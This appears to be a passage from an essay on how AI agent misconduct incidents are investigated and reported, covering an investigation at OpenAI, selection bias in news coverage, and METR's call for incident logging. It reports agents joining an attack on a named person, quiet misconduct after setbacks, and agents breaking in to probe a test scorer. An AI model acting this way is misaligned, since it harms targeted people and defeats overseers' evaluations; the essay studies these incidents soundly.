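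The investigation was limited by its length of six days at OpenAI, its heavy reliance on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI's right to redact non-public information. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. That version also describes an agent that recognized the attack as malicious and decided not to take part, so not every agent that found the message board joined the attack.

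News coverage selects incidents much as a scenario team selects versions. An agent that publishes an attack on a named person is likely to make the news, while one that accepts a rejection and moves on is not. Suppose agents respond to a setback with quiet misconduct 1,000 times and with dramatic misconduct ten times. If people report half of the dramatic cases and 1% of the quiet ones, the public will hear of five dramatic cases and ten quiet ones, so dramatic misconduct will make up a third of the reports but only about 1% of the cases. Companies also filter incidents, because they usually learn of those inside their own systems first and decide what to publish.

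Early reports can get the cause wrong too. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* said the agents had broken in to steal test solutions, but METR's later investigation concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones to find out what motivated the agents and how training and circumstances produced those motives. These logs would help with claims about cause, but estimating how often agents misbehave would also require counting those that met the same obstacles and did nothing wrong.
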